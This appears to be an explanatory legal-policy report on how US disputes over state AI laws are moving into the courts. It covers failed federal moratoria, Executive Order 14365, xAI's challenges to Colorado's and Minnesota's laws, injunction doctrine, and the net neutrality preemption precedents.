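# Litigation instead of legislation as the way the United States settles AI governance

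## Why disputes over AI rules are reaching the courts

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on artificial intelligence (AI). Most AI-specific rules come from the states, which regulate matters such as how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI, and what developers of the largest models must do to prevent a catastrophe. The Trump administration and some AI companies want many of these rules removed because they consider them unlawful or too burdensome. Congress could settle the matter with a national law, but members have tried several times since 2025 without success. The parties are therefore increasingly asking courts to settle disputes that legislation would otherwise resolve.

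### Who can make binding rules

Four kinds of public body can make binding rules about AI. Congress passes federal statutes, which apply nationwide once the president signs them or two thirds of each chamber overrides a veto. Federal agencies write regulations, but only within the powers Congress has given them. The Constitution leaves the fifty state legislatures a general power to protect their residents' health, safety and welfare, so they may regulate AI without authorization from Congress unless federal law or the Constitution prohibits it. Courts decide whether the other three have stayed within their powers, and court decisions also become law.

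A statute sets a general rule in advance. For example, a legislature can require every employer that screens job applicants with AI to tell them so, and the duty then covers thousands of companies that are not in any dispute. A court decides one dispute between named parties. It cannot act until someone with a concrete injury sues, and it then usually answers only the questions the parties raise. Legislators can hold hearings, strike compromises and amend the law the following year, while a judge reviewing a state law mostly has to choose between leaving it in force and blocking all or part of it.

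A judgment can affect people outside the case because of precedent, the rule that courts follow higher courts' earlier rulings on the same legal question. How far a ruling reaches depends on which of the three levels of federal court issued it. Most cases start in one of 94 district courts, usually before a single judge, whose ruling binds only the parties, though other judges may find it convincing. The losing side can appeal to one of 13 courts of appeals, most of which cover a region known as a circuit, and a published appeals ruling binds every district court in that circuit. The Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear and takes only a small share, but its rulings on federal law bind every court in the country, including state courts. An appeals ruling on a Colorado AI law would therefore bind federal trial judges in Colorado and five neighboring states, while judges in California could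 disagree.

Many of these disputes concern preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. The rule comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Express preemption applies when a federal statute explicitly bars states from legislating on a subject. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left states no room to legislate. Conflict preemption applies when it is impossible to obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. All three require a federal law, and there is very little federal law on AI.

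### The failed moratoria

The most direct federal attempt to block state AI rules was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, which House Republicans put into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill of 2025. Section 43201(c), quoted in Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026), would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It offered no federal rules in their place.

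The dispute was mainly about that gap. IT Brew's *How House Republicans are trying to modernize the Commerce Department* (2025) reports an exchange between the two leaders of the House AI task force. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called it nonsensical to spend half a billion dollars on AI for government if every agency then had to navigate fifty different state approaches. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, replied that the Commerce Department could modernize without a ten-year moratorium, and objected that the provision "preempts with nothing." Obernolte's point concerned the government's own purchases, but the moratorium would also have covered private uses of AI. Hung also questions whether the provision was constitutional, because the Supremacy Clause lets federal law displace state laws that conflict with it, and this provision would have displaced state laws even where no conflict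 existed.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision. The rest of the bill became law three days later.

Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws kept trying. In November 2025 President Trump demanded a single federal standard. That month there were also rumors of a plan to attach a moratorium to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). No moratorium became law that way either.

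The proposals of 2026, which Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, surveyed for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), were more varied. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, drafted a bill that would override state laws that conflict with it. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed to put a federal AI standards center in charge of developing voluntary best practices. Jung thinks this would let agencies occupy the whole field and so displace state law by implication. That seems doubtful, since a court would have to infer from voluntary guidance that Congress meant to bar the states from regulating AI.

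The most developed effort was a draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating AI model development, but left in place their general laws and their rules on how companies deploy and use AI. Valerie Foushee, the North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, denounced any preemption of the states, and her commission rejected even this much smaller ban as a basis for talks.

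The two sponsors' current bill, the FRONTIER Act, will lapse if it has not passed when a new Congress convenes in January 2027. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the question then moves to a House with a Democratic majority, and the sponsors are rewriting the bill to protect stricter state rules. The change of majority may not end the deadlock. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes that members who want heavier regulation will need a bill that survives a veto from a president who wants light regulation.

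### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, with no federal AI statute expected soon, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written instruction to federal departments. He began by complaining about a patchwork of fifty regulatory regimes. He singled out Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination," which he wrote might force AI models to produce false results. He then gave officials seven tasks, of which they had clearly finished two by late November 2026.

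| Task | Who | Deadline | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | Attorney general | January 10, 2026 | Done on January 9 |
| Publish an evaluation that names "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce secretary | March 11, 2026 | Missed; almost certainly still unpublished |
| Issue a notice barring states with such laws from certain leftover broadband money | Commerce secretary | March 11, 2026 | Missed; still unreleased on September 29 |
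| Consider similar conditions on other discretionary grants | All agencies | None | No sign by June of money withheld |
| Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that would override state laws | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the Commerce evaluation | Waiting on the evaluation in June |
| Explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | Missed; draft out for comment on July 1 |
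| Recommend a federal statute that overrides conflicting state laws | White House advisers | None | Four-page framework on March 20 |

The statute that the order recommends must leave alone otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, and states' own purchase and use of AI. Klapper and colleagues, lawyers at Jenner & Block, caution that Trump did not explicitly promise the same for lawsuits or agency action. The White House has said separately that it will not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

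The order does not cancel any state law, and Trump could not have done that by order. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, statutes and treaties, and a president's instruction to his own officials is none of these. An executive order can override state law only where it carries out a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, and Congress has passed no statute giving him power over state AI laws. The Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had directed state courts to give effect to an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners, and the justices held that his memorandum did not override Texas's rules on reopening criminal cases.

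Trump wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to obtain a national standard, and he presented the lawsuits and funding conditions as a way to hold back the most onerous state laws until one exists. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has argued since the week of the signing that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Butler is right on this narrow point, although EPIC opposes the administration's whole approach to AI.

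In practice, someone has to sue to block a state AI law. The law firm Baker Botts told clients in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* that even a published Commerce Department list would not invalidate any state law. California's and Texas's AI laws would stay fully enforceable until the Justice Department sued and a judge issued an injunction ordering enforcement to stop, which could take months or years.

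### Whether the Commerce list exists

Other parts of the order depend on the Commerce Department's evaluation, which is supposed to identify the states that lose broadband money and possible targets for lawsuits, and to trigger a deadline for the FCC. Sources disagree about whether the department ever published it.

AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* (2026) is almost certainly wrong that the Commerce Department released its assessment of state AI laws on March 11, 2026, the due date. The entry says the assessment named four laws: Colorado's AI Act, two California transparency statutes and New York's RAISE Act, which imposes safety requirements on AI developers. But Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found on April 24 that Commerce had neither completed nor announced the evaluation, and Jung wrote on June 22 that it was still unpublished. As late as November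 29, Broadband Breakfast counted an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement as the main federal attempts to override state laws, and did not include a Commerce list. Another entry, *News March 11 2026* (2026), also casts doubt on the wiki's reliability. It lists an FTC policy statement among that day's events, but the FTC only voted to seek comment on a proposed statement on July 1. The wiki may have recorded what the order required on the due date as if it had happened.

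The broadband threat has stalled too. The order targets money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a federal grant program of about $42 billion, that states may spend on things other than building networks. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported on September 29 that Commerce had not released the notice tying this money to AI laws, and that its missed deadlines were delaying states' use of up to $21 billion. The agency in charge first wants to know what a new round of network building will cost. By the timetable in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026), that round could run until June 2027 if each step takes its full time. States are waiting for the money regardless of their AI laws.

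### What is left for the courts

The states have kept legislating. S&P Global, using figures from the legislative tracker MultiState, reported that states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025. The law firm Orrick's tracker, *AI Law Center* (2025), listed over 160 state AI laws in force or on the way in December 2025. That total seems low if 145 laws passed in one year alone. The trackers presumably use different definitions of an AI law, so both figures are best read as rough estimates.

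Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that lawmakers, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before. The same report, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), describes an Illinois bill that would make large AI developers hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their own safety policies. The bill passed almost unanimously. When asked about Trump's threat, its sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, said Illinois was "pretty independent."

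The attorney general's one-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), set up a task force in the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws. Its lawyers may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful." The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reads the last phrase as covering any other legal basis the department can come up with. The preemption argument is hard to make while there are so few federal AI rules, so the government and AI companies turn to the Constitution, especially its protections for interstate trade and free speech.

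Even a successful lawsuit has a limited effect at first. Jung, who favors a federal standard, concedes that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time and that the challengers must prove each one unlawful. At the 2025 rate, states pass a new AI-related law about every two and a half days. The Task Force has joined one challenge, to Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced that law before any court ruled on it.

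## How a challenge to a state AI law moves through a court

Two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, illustrate most of the steps in a challenge to a state AI law. The first, *xAI v. Weiser*, challenged Colorado's AI Act, the anti-discrimination law that Trump singled out in his executive order. The second, *xAI v. Ellison*, challenges Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which turn a photo of a real person into a realistic nude or partly nude image. The cases are named after the states' attorneys general, Phil Weiser and Keith Ellison. Colorado replaced its law five weeks after xAI sued, and the Minnesota case went to an appeals court. As of early October 2026, no judge in either case had ruled on the merits, meaning whether the law was constitutional.

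### Who can sue, and whom they sue

Federal courts decide only real disputes, so a plaintiff must first show standing. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the plaintiff must show that it has suffered or is about to suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant is responsible for it, and that a court order could remedy it. A company cannot sue merely because it thinks a state's AI law is bad policy.

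A company can challenge a new law without first breaking it and waiting for a penalty. The Supreme Court set out the requirements in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a case about an Ohio ban on false statements in election campaigns. The plaintiff must intend to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the statute arguably forbids, and must face a credible threat of enforcement. Past prosecutions and warning letters help to prove the threat. A new law has no such history, but judges generally assume that the state intends to enforce it unless officials promise otherwise.

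Minnesota argues that xAI lacks standing, according to the docket summary in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, from Pamela Chestek's tracker AI Challenge Watch. The argument has some force because xAI says its image tool, Grok Imagine, has "rigorous protections" against making sexualized images of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). If the tool never did what Minnesota bans, the ban would do xAI little harm. xAI's best answer is probably that no filter is perfect. It has sued users it accuses of evading Grok's safeguards, and it complains that the Minnesota law does not exempt companies that police misuse. One user who got past the filter could therefore expose xAI to a penalty.

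The defendant is usually an official because the Constitution protects states themselves from most private suits in federal court. Under *Ex parte Young* (1908), plaintiffs can instead ask a judge to order the responsible official to stop enforcing an unconstitutional law. This works only where an official enforces the law. When Texas left enforcement of an abortion ban to private lawsuits, the Supreme Court let only a small part of the clinics' challenge go ahead in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021). Minnesota's law provides for both civil penalties and lawsuits by victims. An order against Ellison would stop the state from seeking penalties, but it probably would not stop a victim from suing xAI for damages. The company would have to raise its constitutional objections as a defense in the victim's lawsuit.

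A suit against a state official normally must be filed in that official's own state, so xAI sued in the federal district courts of Colorado and Minnesota. Appeals from Colorado go to the Tenth Circuit in Denver, and appeals from Minnesota go to the Eighth Circuit in St. Louis. xAI could have sued in state court, where judges must also apply the federal Constitution, but companies usually prefer federal judges. Companies also have a reason to sue early. Under *Younger v. Harris* (1971), a federal judge will often refuse to interfere once a state has begun its own enforcement case, and the company must then make its arguments in that case.

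### The test for a preliminary injunction

A lawsuit can take years to reach a final judgment. A company that obeys an unconstitutional law in the meantime usually cannot recover the cost, because states are largely immune from damages claims. The first major dispute is therefore over a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while the case continues. A judge can act faster by issuing a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts no more than 14 days and gives the judge time to hear both sides fully.

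The test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could harm whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court held that anyone who asks for a preliminary injunction must show four things:

1. They are likely to succeed on the merits.
2. They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
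3. The balance of equities tips in their favor, meaning that the harm they would suffer without the order outweighs the harm it would do to the other side.
4. The order is in the public interest.

Lower courts had sometimes accepted a mere possibility of irreparable harm if the plaintiff's legal case was strong. The justices rejected this standard and required the harm to be likely. They held that the need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm to the animals, and they lifted the restrictions the Navy had contested. They did not decide whether the Navy had broken environmental law. A plaintiff with a good legal argument can therefore lose at this stage.

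Irreparable harm is harm that a court cannot remedy later, usually because money would not make up for it. In free speech cases it is normally easy to show, since the Supreme Court said in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment rights, even briefly, is irreparable harm. When the government is the defendant, judges generally treat the last two requirements as one question, on the theory that the government represents the public.

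Appeals courts also differ in how they apply the test. The Eighth Circuit requires some plaintiffs to show only a fair chance of winning, but anyone seeking to block a state statute must show that they will probably win. The court sets this higher standard because it gives weight to the democratic process that produced the law.

### Minnesota: an injunction refused for delay

Minnesota's ban on AI nudification passed the state Senate unanimously, and only one House member did not support it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which draws on local reporting. The governor signed it in May 2026. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that show an intimate body part of an identifiable person when the original photo does not show it. Penalties reach $500,000 per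 violation. Minnesota says it acted because products such as Grok Imagine were generating a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material.

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect on August 1. It argued that the ban restricts speech because of its content and covers far too much. On July 29 it asked for an emergency order. Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31 because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor's signature, which suggested to him that the harm was not immediate.

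The Justice Department then sided with xAI. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported on August 20 that the department had that week filed a statement of interest, a document that gives a court the federal government's views on a case between other parties. Filing one does not make the government a party, so the department cannot appeal if the judge disagrees. The filing is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement that it would not target state laws that protect children, since Minnesota defends its ban partly as a way to protect them.

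The statement did not change the result. On September 4 Frank denied the preliminary injunction, again mainly because xAI had been slow to sue, and found no irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that he also concluded "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favored the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits.

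In Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), Mike Masnick, who writes about technology law, says he has no sympathy for Musk and thinks a state should stop people from using AI to undress others without their consent, but he considers the law badly drafted. Its definition of intimate parts, taken from Minnesota's criminal code, includes the inner thigh, and the law applies even when the person in the photo agrees. By the legal expert Kathryn Tewson's reading, if she uploaded a photo of herself in a sundress and asked Grok to show her in a bikini, Grok would violate the law by doing so.

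xAI made a similar argument to the judge. Minnesota already had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, which the state's highest court upheld in *State v. Casillas* (2020). The court relied on limits in that law: it applied only to people who acted intentionally and without consent, and it exempted material such as journalism. xAI complains that the new law has none of these limits. It also objects that the ban covers images nobody shares, as well as medical and religious illustrations.

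These objections are serious, and Frank answered none of them in his ruling. He did not have to, since a plaintiff who fails to show irreparable harm loses under *Winter* however strong the rest of the case is. Other judges have also treated delay as a sign that a plaintiff does not face an emergency. But under *Elrod* any loss of free speech is irreparable, and a company's slowness in filing does not make a speech restriction less harmful once it takes effect. Masnick's criticism is strongest here. Frank's approach is easier to defend for the emergency order of July 31, when he had two days to consider a law that xAI had known about since May.

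### The appeal

Most rulings in a lawsuit cannot be appealed until the case is over, but federal law lets either side immediately appeal an order that grants or refuses an injunction. xAI appealed on the day it lost. Appeals judges review whether the trial judge abused their discretion, but they decide questions of law afresh.

An appeal can take many months, so the losing side can ask the appeals court for an injunction that lasts until the court rules. xAI asked for one, and the Eighth Circuit granted it on October 2, after the ban had been in force for two months. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

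Judges who consider such a request normally look at how likely the appeal is to succeed, so the order probably means that the panel saw some merit in xAI's position. But the order gives no reasons, and the judges may have thought that the law violates the First Amendment or only that Frank gave too much weight to the delay. It also gives other judges little to follow. If the Eighth Circuit agrees with xAI, it could still send the case back for Frank to consider the merits instead of deciding them itself. The loser could then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

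### Who an injunction protects

Until 2025, a single trial judge sometimes blocked a government policy for everyone, including people who had not sued. Three judges did this to Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that these universal injunctions probably exceed the powers that Congress gave the federal courts. A judge can give complete relief to the plaintiffs who have standing, but generally no more than that.

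*CASA* was about a federal policy, but its reasoning concerns what federal judges can do, so it applies to state laws too. In *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), the justices had already narrowed an order blocking an Idaho law statewide so that the order protected only the families who had sued.

The Minnesota ban is probably blocked only for xAI, although news reports described it as blocked or on hold without that limit. xAI's original motion asked the court to bar enforcement against xAI. If the Eighth Circuit's order goes no further than that, Minnesota can still enforce the ban against every other maker of nudification tools, and those companies would have to bring their own cases.

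Some kinds of suit can protect more people. A trade association can sue on behalf of its members and win an injunction that covers them. Plaintiffs can bring a class action, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position. The justices still allowed class actions in *CASA*, and within two weeks a judge in New Hampshire had blocked the citizenship order again through one. A suit by the federal government could also produce a broader order, because a state that kept enforcing a preempted law against anyone would be interfering with federal law.

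### Colorado: a law rewritten without a ruling

Colorado's AI Act covered software used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. It required the companies that build or use such software to disclose information, report problems and take steps to prevent discrimination. The act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. xAI sued on April 9, almost twelve weeks earlier, which made it much harder to accuse the company of delay.

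On April 24 the federal government asked to intervene, which means to become a party to the case. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out its only claim, that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The department objected that Colorado required companies to prevent disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral system produces worse results for one race or sex without anyone intending it. A company might have to take race or sex into account to correct such a result, and the Constitution severely limits when a state can require that. The department also objected that the law exempted systems meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination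 Law* explains that, in the government's view, this exemption would let companies intentionally treat people differently by race or sex without the justification the Constitution requires.

The second complaint seems stronger than the first. Federal law has prohibited some employment practices with a disparate impact since the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991. The Supreme Court has never held that such rules violate equal protection, though Justice Antonin Scalia raised the possibility in 2009. Accepting the department's first complaint would have cast doubt on federal civil rights law as well as Colorado's.

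The department's choice of claim is a little surprising. The law firm Manatt, in *The Coming AI Preemption War*, expected the department to attack the Colorado law mainly as compelled speech, and xAI's own suit also included an interstate commerce claim. The reason may be procedural. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 expressly allows the attorney general to join a private suit over the denial of equal protection because of race or sex, but it has no similar provision for speech or commerce claims.

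The parties soon agreed to wait. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI would not ask for a preliminary injunction until Weiser had finished writing rules to implement the law, and Weiser would not enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on that request. The judge approved the pause on April 27. xAI thus got the protection an injunction would have given it, at least for a while, without having to meet any part of the *Winter* test. Weiser did not have to defend a law whose details were unsettled. His promise covered only xAI, so other companies still had to prepare for June 30.

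On May 14 Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law that relies mainly on telling people when AI is involved in decisions about them. The lawsuit was only part of the reason. Polis had asked legislators to improve the original law when he signed it, and in 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. The lawsuit, and the federal government's decision to join it, probably made legislators less willing to postpone the law again or leave it alone. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because they were also hearing from businesses and consumer groups.

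The repeal removed the law that xAI had sued to block. Federal courts have no power to decide a moot case, meaning one in which a ruling would no longer make any practical difference to the parties. Governments sometimes take advantage of this by changing a law while it is being challenged. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York* (2020), the city relaxed a gun rule after the Supreme Court agreed to review it, and the justices ended the case without deciding whether the old rule was constitutional. A plaintiff can sometimes keep a case alive by claiming damages for past harm, but this rarely works against a state official because of the state's immunity. Unless xAI amends its complaint to challenge the new law, the court will normally dismiss the case.

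A state that repeals a challenged law before a final ruling may also avoid paying the challengers' legal fees. People who win civil rights cases against state officials can usually recover those fees. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), drivers had obtained a preliminary injunction against a Virginia law that suspended licenses over unpaid court fines, and the state then repealed the law. The Supreme Court held that the drivers could not recover fees because no court had conclusively decided the case in their favor.

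Colorado's retreat gave xAI most of what it wanted but set no precedent. If another state passed a similar law, the department would have to make its equal protection argument from the beginning. The administration kept using the Colorado law as an example even after the state repealed it. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new federal proposal specifically mentioned the law.

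### What the AI Litigation Task Force can do

The Task Force is a group of government lawyers who can sue a state, ask to join someone else's suit, or file a statement of interest. It cannot make rules, fine a state, or take away a state's funding, and only a judge can block a law it objects to. Under the January memorandum, the Department of Justice must consult White House advisers, including the president's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, about which state laws to challenge.

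The Justice Department's strongest option in principle is to sue in the federal government's own name. It did so over a state immigration law in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), and the Supreme Court blocked three of the four challenged provisions. But Arizona's law could conflict with detailed federal immigration statutes, and Congress has passed almost nothing comparable on AI. The department could argue that a state AI law violates companies' right to free speech, but it may not be entitled to sue over other people's constitutional rights. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit over police abuse because Congress had not authorized the attorney general to bring it. That ruling is binding in only one federal circuit, but it helps explain why the department might prefer to support a company that has already sued.

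Its known record in court fits this pattern. The department joined xAI's case in Colorado and filed the statement of interest in Minnesota, but it does not seem to have brought its own case against a state AI law. Even the Colorado intervention may not have been entirely the Task Force's work, since the announcement quoted the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil Divisions and did not mention the Task Force. In June, weeks after that intervention, the Associated Press reported that the White House had given no indication of going to court against a state's AI law, presumably counting only suits that the government starts itself.

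In a memo of October 13, Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered the Task Force folded into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026). The name follows an order from Trump that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence." The January memorandum had made challenging state laws the old unit's sole responsibility. The department can still sue states, but the new task force also leads its work on AI crime, including fraud and threats from foreign states. On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026), in coordination with the new task force, published guidance on how prosecutors should assess companies' efforts to follow the law when they use AI. The guidance does not concern state legislation.

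### One law at a time

Lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, as Jung observes, because each suit needs a plaintiff whom the law affects, a defendant who enforces it, and a court in that state. A judge who finds one provision unconstitutional will usually leave the rest of the law in force if it can work without that provision. After *CASA*, a ruling may protect only the company that won it.

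A state can also change its law and make the challenger start again. In a case unrelated to AI, the Justice Department sued over an Illinois law that gives in-state tuition rates to some immigrants who are in the country illegally. Illinois amended the law, and on December 3, 2026 the department filed a second suit against the amended version.

The argument is weaker once a case reaches a higher court. A published Eighth Circuit ruling on Minnesota's ban would bind federal trial judges in seven states, and legislators across the country would have to account for a Supreme Court ruling on the same question. But a higher court can rule only if the case lasts long enough to reach it, and the challenge to Colorado's law lasted five weeks before the state replaced the law.

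## When a federal agency can override the states: net neutrality

In the fight over net neutrality, several appeals courts ruled on whether a federal agency can cancel state laws when Congress has not told it to, a question courts have not yet reached in the AI lawsuits. Net neutrality is the principle that companies that connect homes and phones to the internet should treat all traffic alike, without blocking websites, slowing some of them down, or giving faster delivery to those that pay. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, repealed its net neutrality rules in 2018 and tried to stop the states from writing their own. In his December 2025 order on AI, President Trump seeks something similar from the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices.

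### Three kinds of preemption

Express preemption is the easiest kind to recognize because Congress writes it into the statute. The Communications Act, the main federal law on telephones and broadcasting, bars states from regulating the rates that mobile phone companies charge. A state that capped the price of a mobile plan would lose in court even if the cap harmed no federal program. Judges usually infer from such a clause that Congress left alone the state laws the clause doesn't cover.

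Field preemption doesn't require such a clause, because courts infer it from how thorough the federal regulation is. Michigan once required natural gas pipeline companies to get its approval before issuing long-term securities. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988) because Congress had given a federal commission exclusive authority over the rates and facilities of companies that sell gas wholesale across state lines. A state law in a field occupied by federal law fails even if it agrees with the federal rules. The Supreme Court has described field preemption as rare.

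Conflict preemption can override a state law that obstructs Congress's goals, as in *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978). Washington State had banned the largest oil tankers from Puget Sound. Congress had given the secretary of transportation the power to impose such a ban, and the secretary had chosen not to. The Supreme Court held that this choice displaced the state's ban, so an agency's decision not to regulate can override state law. Internet companies later relied on this point.

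Courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, including consumer protection, unless its purpose was clear. A company that claims a state law is an obstacle to federal policy has to show more than some tension between the two.

### Two legal classes of internet service

The FCC's power over a company depends on the class of service the company provides. Title II of the Communications Act covers "telecommunications services," such as ordinary telephone lines. Their providers are common carriers, which must charge reasonable prices and may not unjustly discriminate among customers. Title I covers "information services," over which the FCC has only ancillary authority, meaning it can make a rule for them only if the rule helps it carry out a specific duty that Congress gave it elsewhere.

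Broadband has features of both a telecommunications service and an information service. A provider carries data, as a telephone company carries calls, but it also handles information by looking up web addresses and storing copies of popular pages. In *Brand X* (2005) the Supreme Court found the statute ambiguous and let the FCC treat cable broadband as an information service. The Court applied the *Chevron* doctrine, from a 1984 case, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. After *Brand X*, each new administration could choose the class it preferred.

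The Ninth Circuit, in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), a case about California's net neutrality law, described the result as an "off-again, on-again history."

| Period | Legal class of broadband | Federal net neutrality rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Information service | The FCC tried to impose them; courts struck its attempts down in 2010 and 2014 |
| 2015 to 2018 | Telecommunications service | In force; an appeals court upheld them in 2016 |
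| 2018 to 2024 | Information service | The FCC repealed them; an appeals court upheld the repeal in 2019 |
| 2024 to January 2025 | Telecommunications service, by FCC order | The FCC restored them, but a court suspended them before they took effect |
| Since January 2025 | Information service, by court ruling | None |

The failures of 2010 and 2014 established that the FCC could not impose net neutrality on an information service, so when the agency moved broadband back to Title I in 2018, it also gave up its power to write net neutrality rules. The agency acknowledged this in the repeal order, where it found no remaining source of authority for such rules.

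### The FCC's ban on state rules

The 2018 order included what the FCC called a Preemption Directive. It barred any state or local requirement inconsistent with the federal policy of light regulation, including any that would bring back the repealed rules. The FCC thought providers would invest more without federal rules or a patchwork of state ones.

States, consumer groups and the software company Mozilla sued. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the repeal and sent a few issues, including public safety, back to the agency. Two of the three judges doubted that broadband was still mainly an information service, since customers now relied on their provider for little besides the connection. But they considered themselves bound by *Brand X*.

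The same judges struck down the Preemption Directive by two votes to one. They relied on *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), in which the FCC had tried to make state regulators use its accounting methods when they set local telephone rates. Congress had left local rates to the states, and the Supreme Court held that an agency can override state law only within the authority Congress has given it, because otherwise the agency could expand its own powers. The FCC had no authority to impose net neutrality rules on an information service, so it could not forbid the states from imposing them.

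Title II lets the FCC decline to apply a requirement it finds unnecessary, and states then may not apply that requirement either. The FCC could have achieved its goal by keeping broadband under Title II and using this power to lift most of the rules and bar states from applying them. Because it had rejected Title II altogether, the court would not let it use this power.

### California and New York

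In 2018, before the *Mozilla* ruling, California passed SB 822, which restored the substance of the 2015 federal rules for customers in the state. Industry groups and the Justice Department sued. The two sides agreed to pause the case until the court had decided *Mozilla*, as xAI and Colorado would agree to pause theirs in 2026. By the time California's case resumed, the industry could no longer rely on the Preemption Directive and had to argue that the state's law conflicted with the repeal itself.

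A trial judge refused to block the law in February 2021, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in January 2022. The companies compared their situation to *Ray*, because a federal agency had decided that there should be no rule. But the secretary of transportation in *Ray* could have banned the large tankers, while the FCC no longer had any power to impose net neutrality. The judges also rejected the argument that federal law occupied the whole field of interstate communications. Maine, Minnesota and Nevada already regulated what broadband companies did with customers' data. Throughout the Communications Act, Congress had expressly banned particular kinds of state regulation, which would have been pointless if states could not regulate at all. Under a savings clause, the 1996 amendments to the act also would not displace state law unless they did so expressly.

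The court decided only that the industry was unlikely to win. One of the judges, J. Clifford Wallace, complained that parties use appeals over preliminary injunctions to find out what a higher court thinks, and that little had happened in the trial court for nearly a year as a result. The industry groups dropped the suit in May 2022, apparently because they had learned enough from the appeal. The Justice Department had withdrawn in 2021, after Joe Biden became president. A federal challenge to a state law can thus end when a new administration takes office, even if the companies want to continue.

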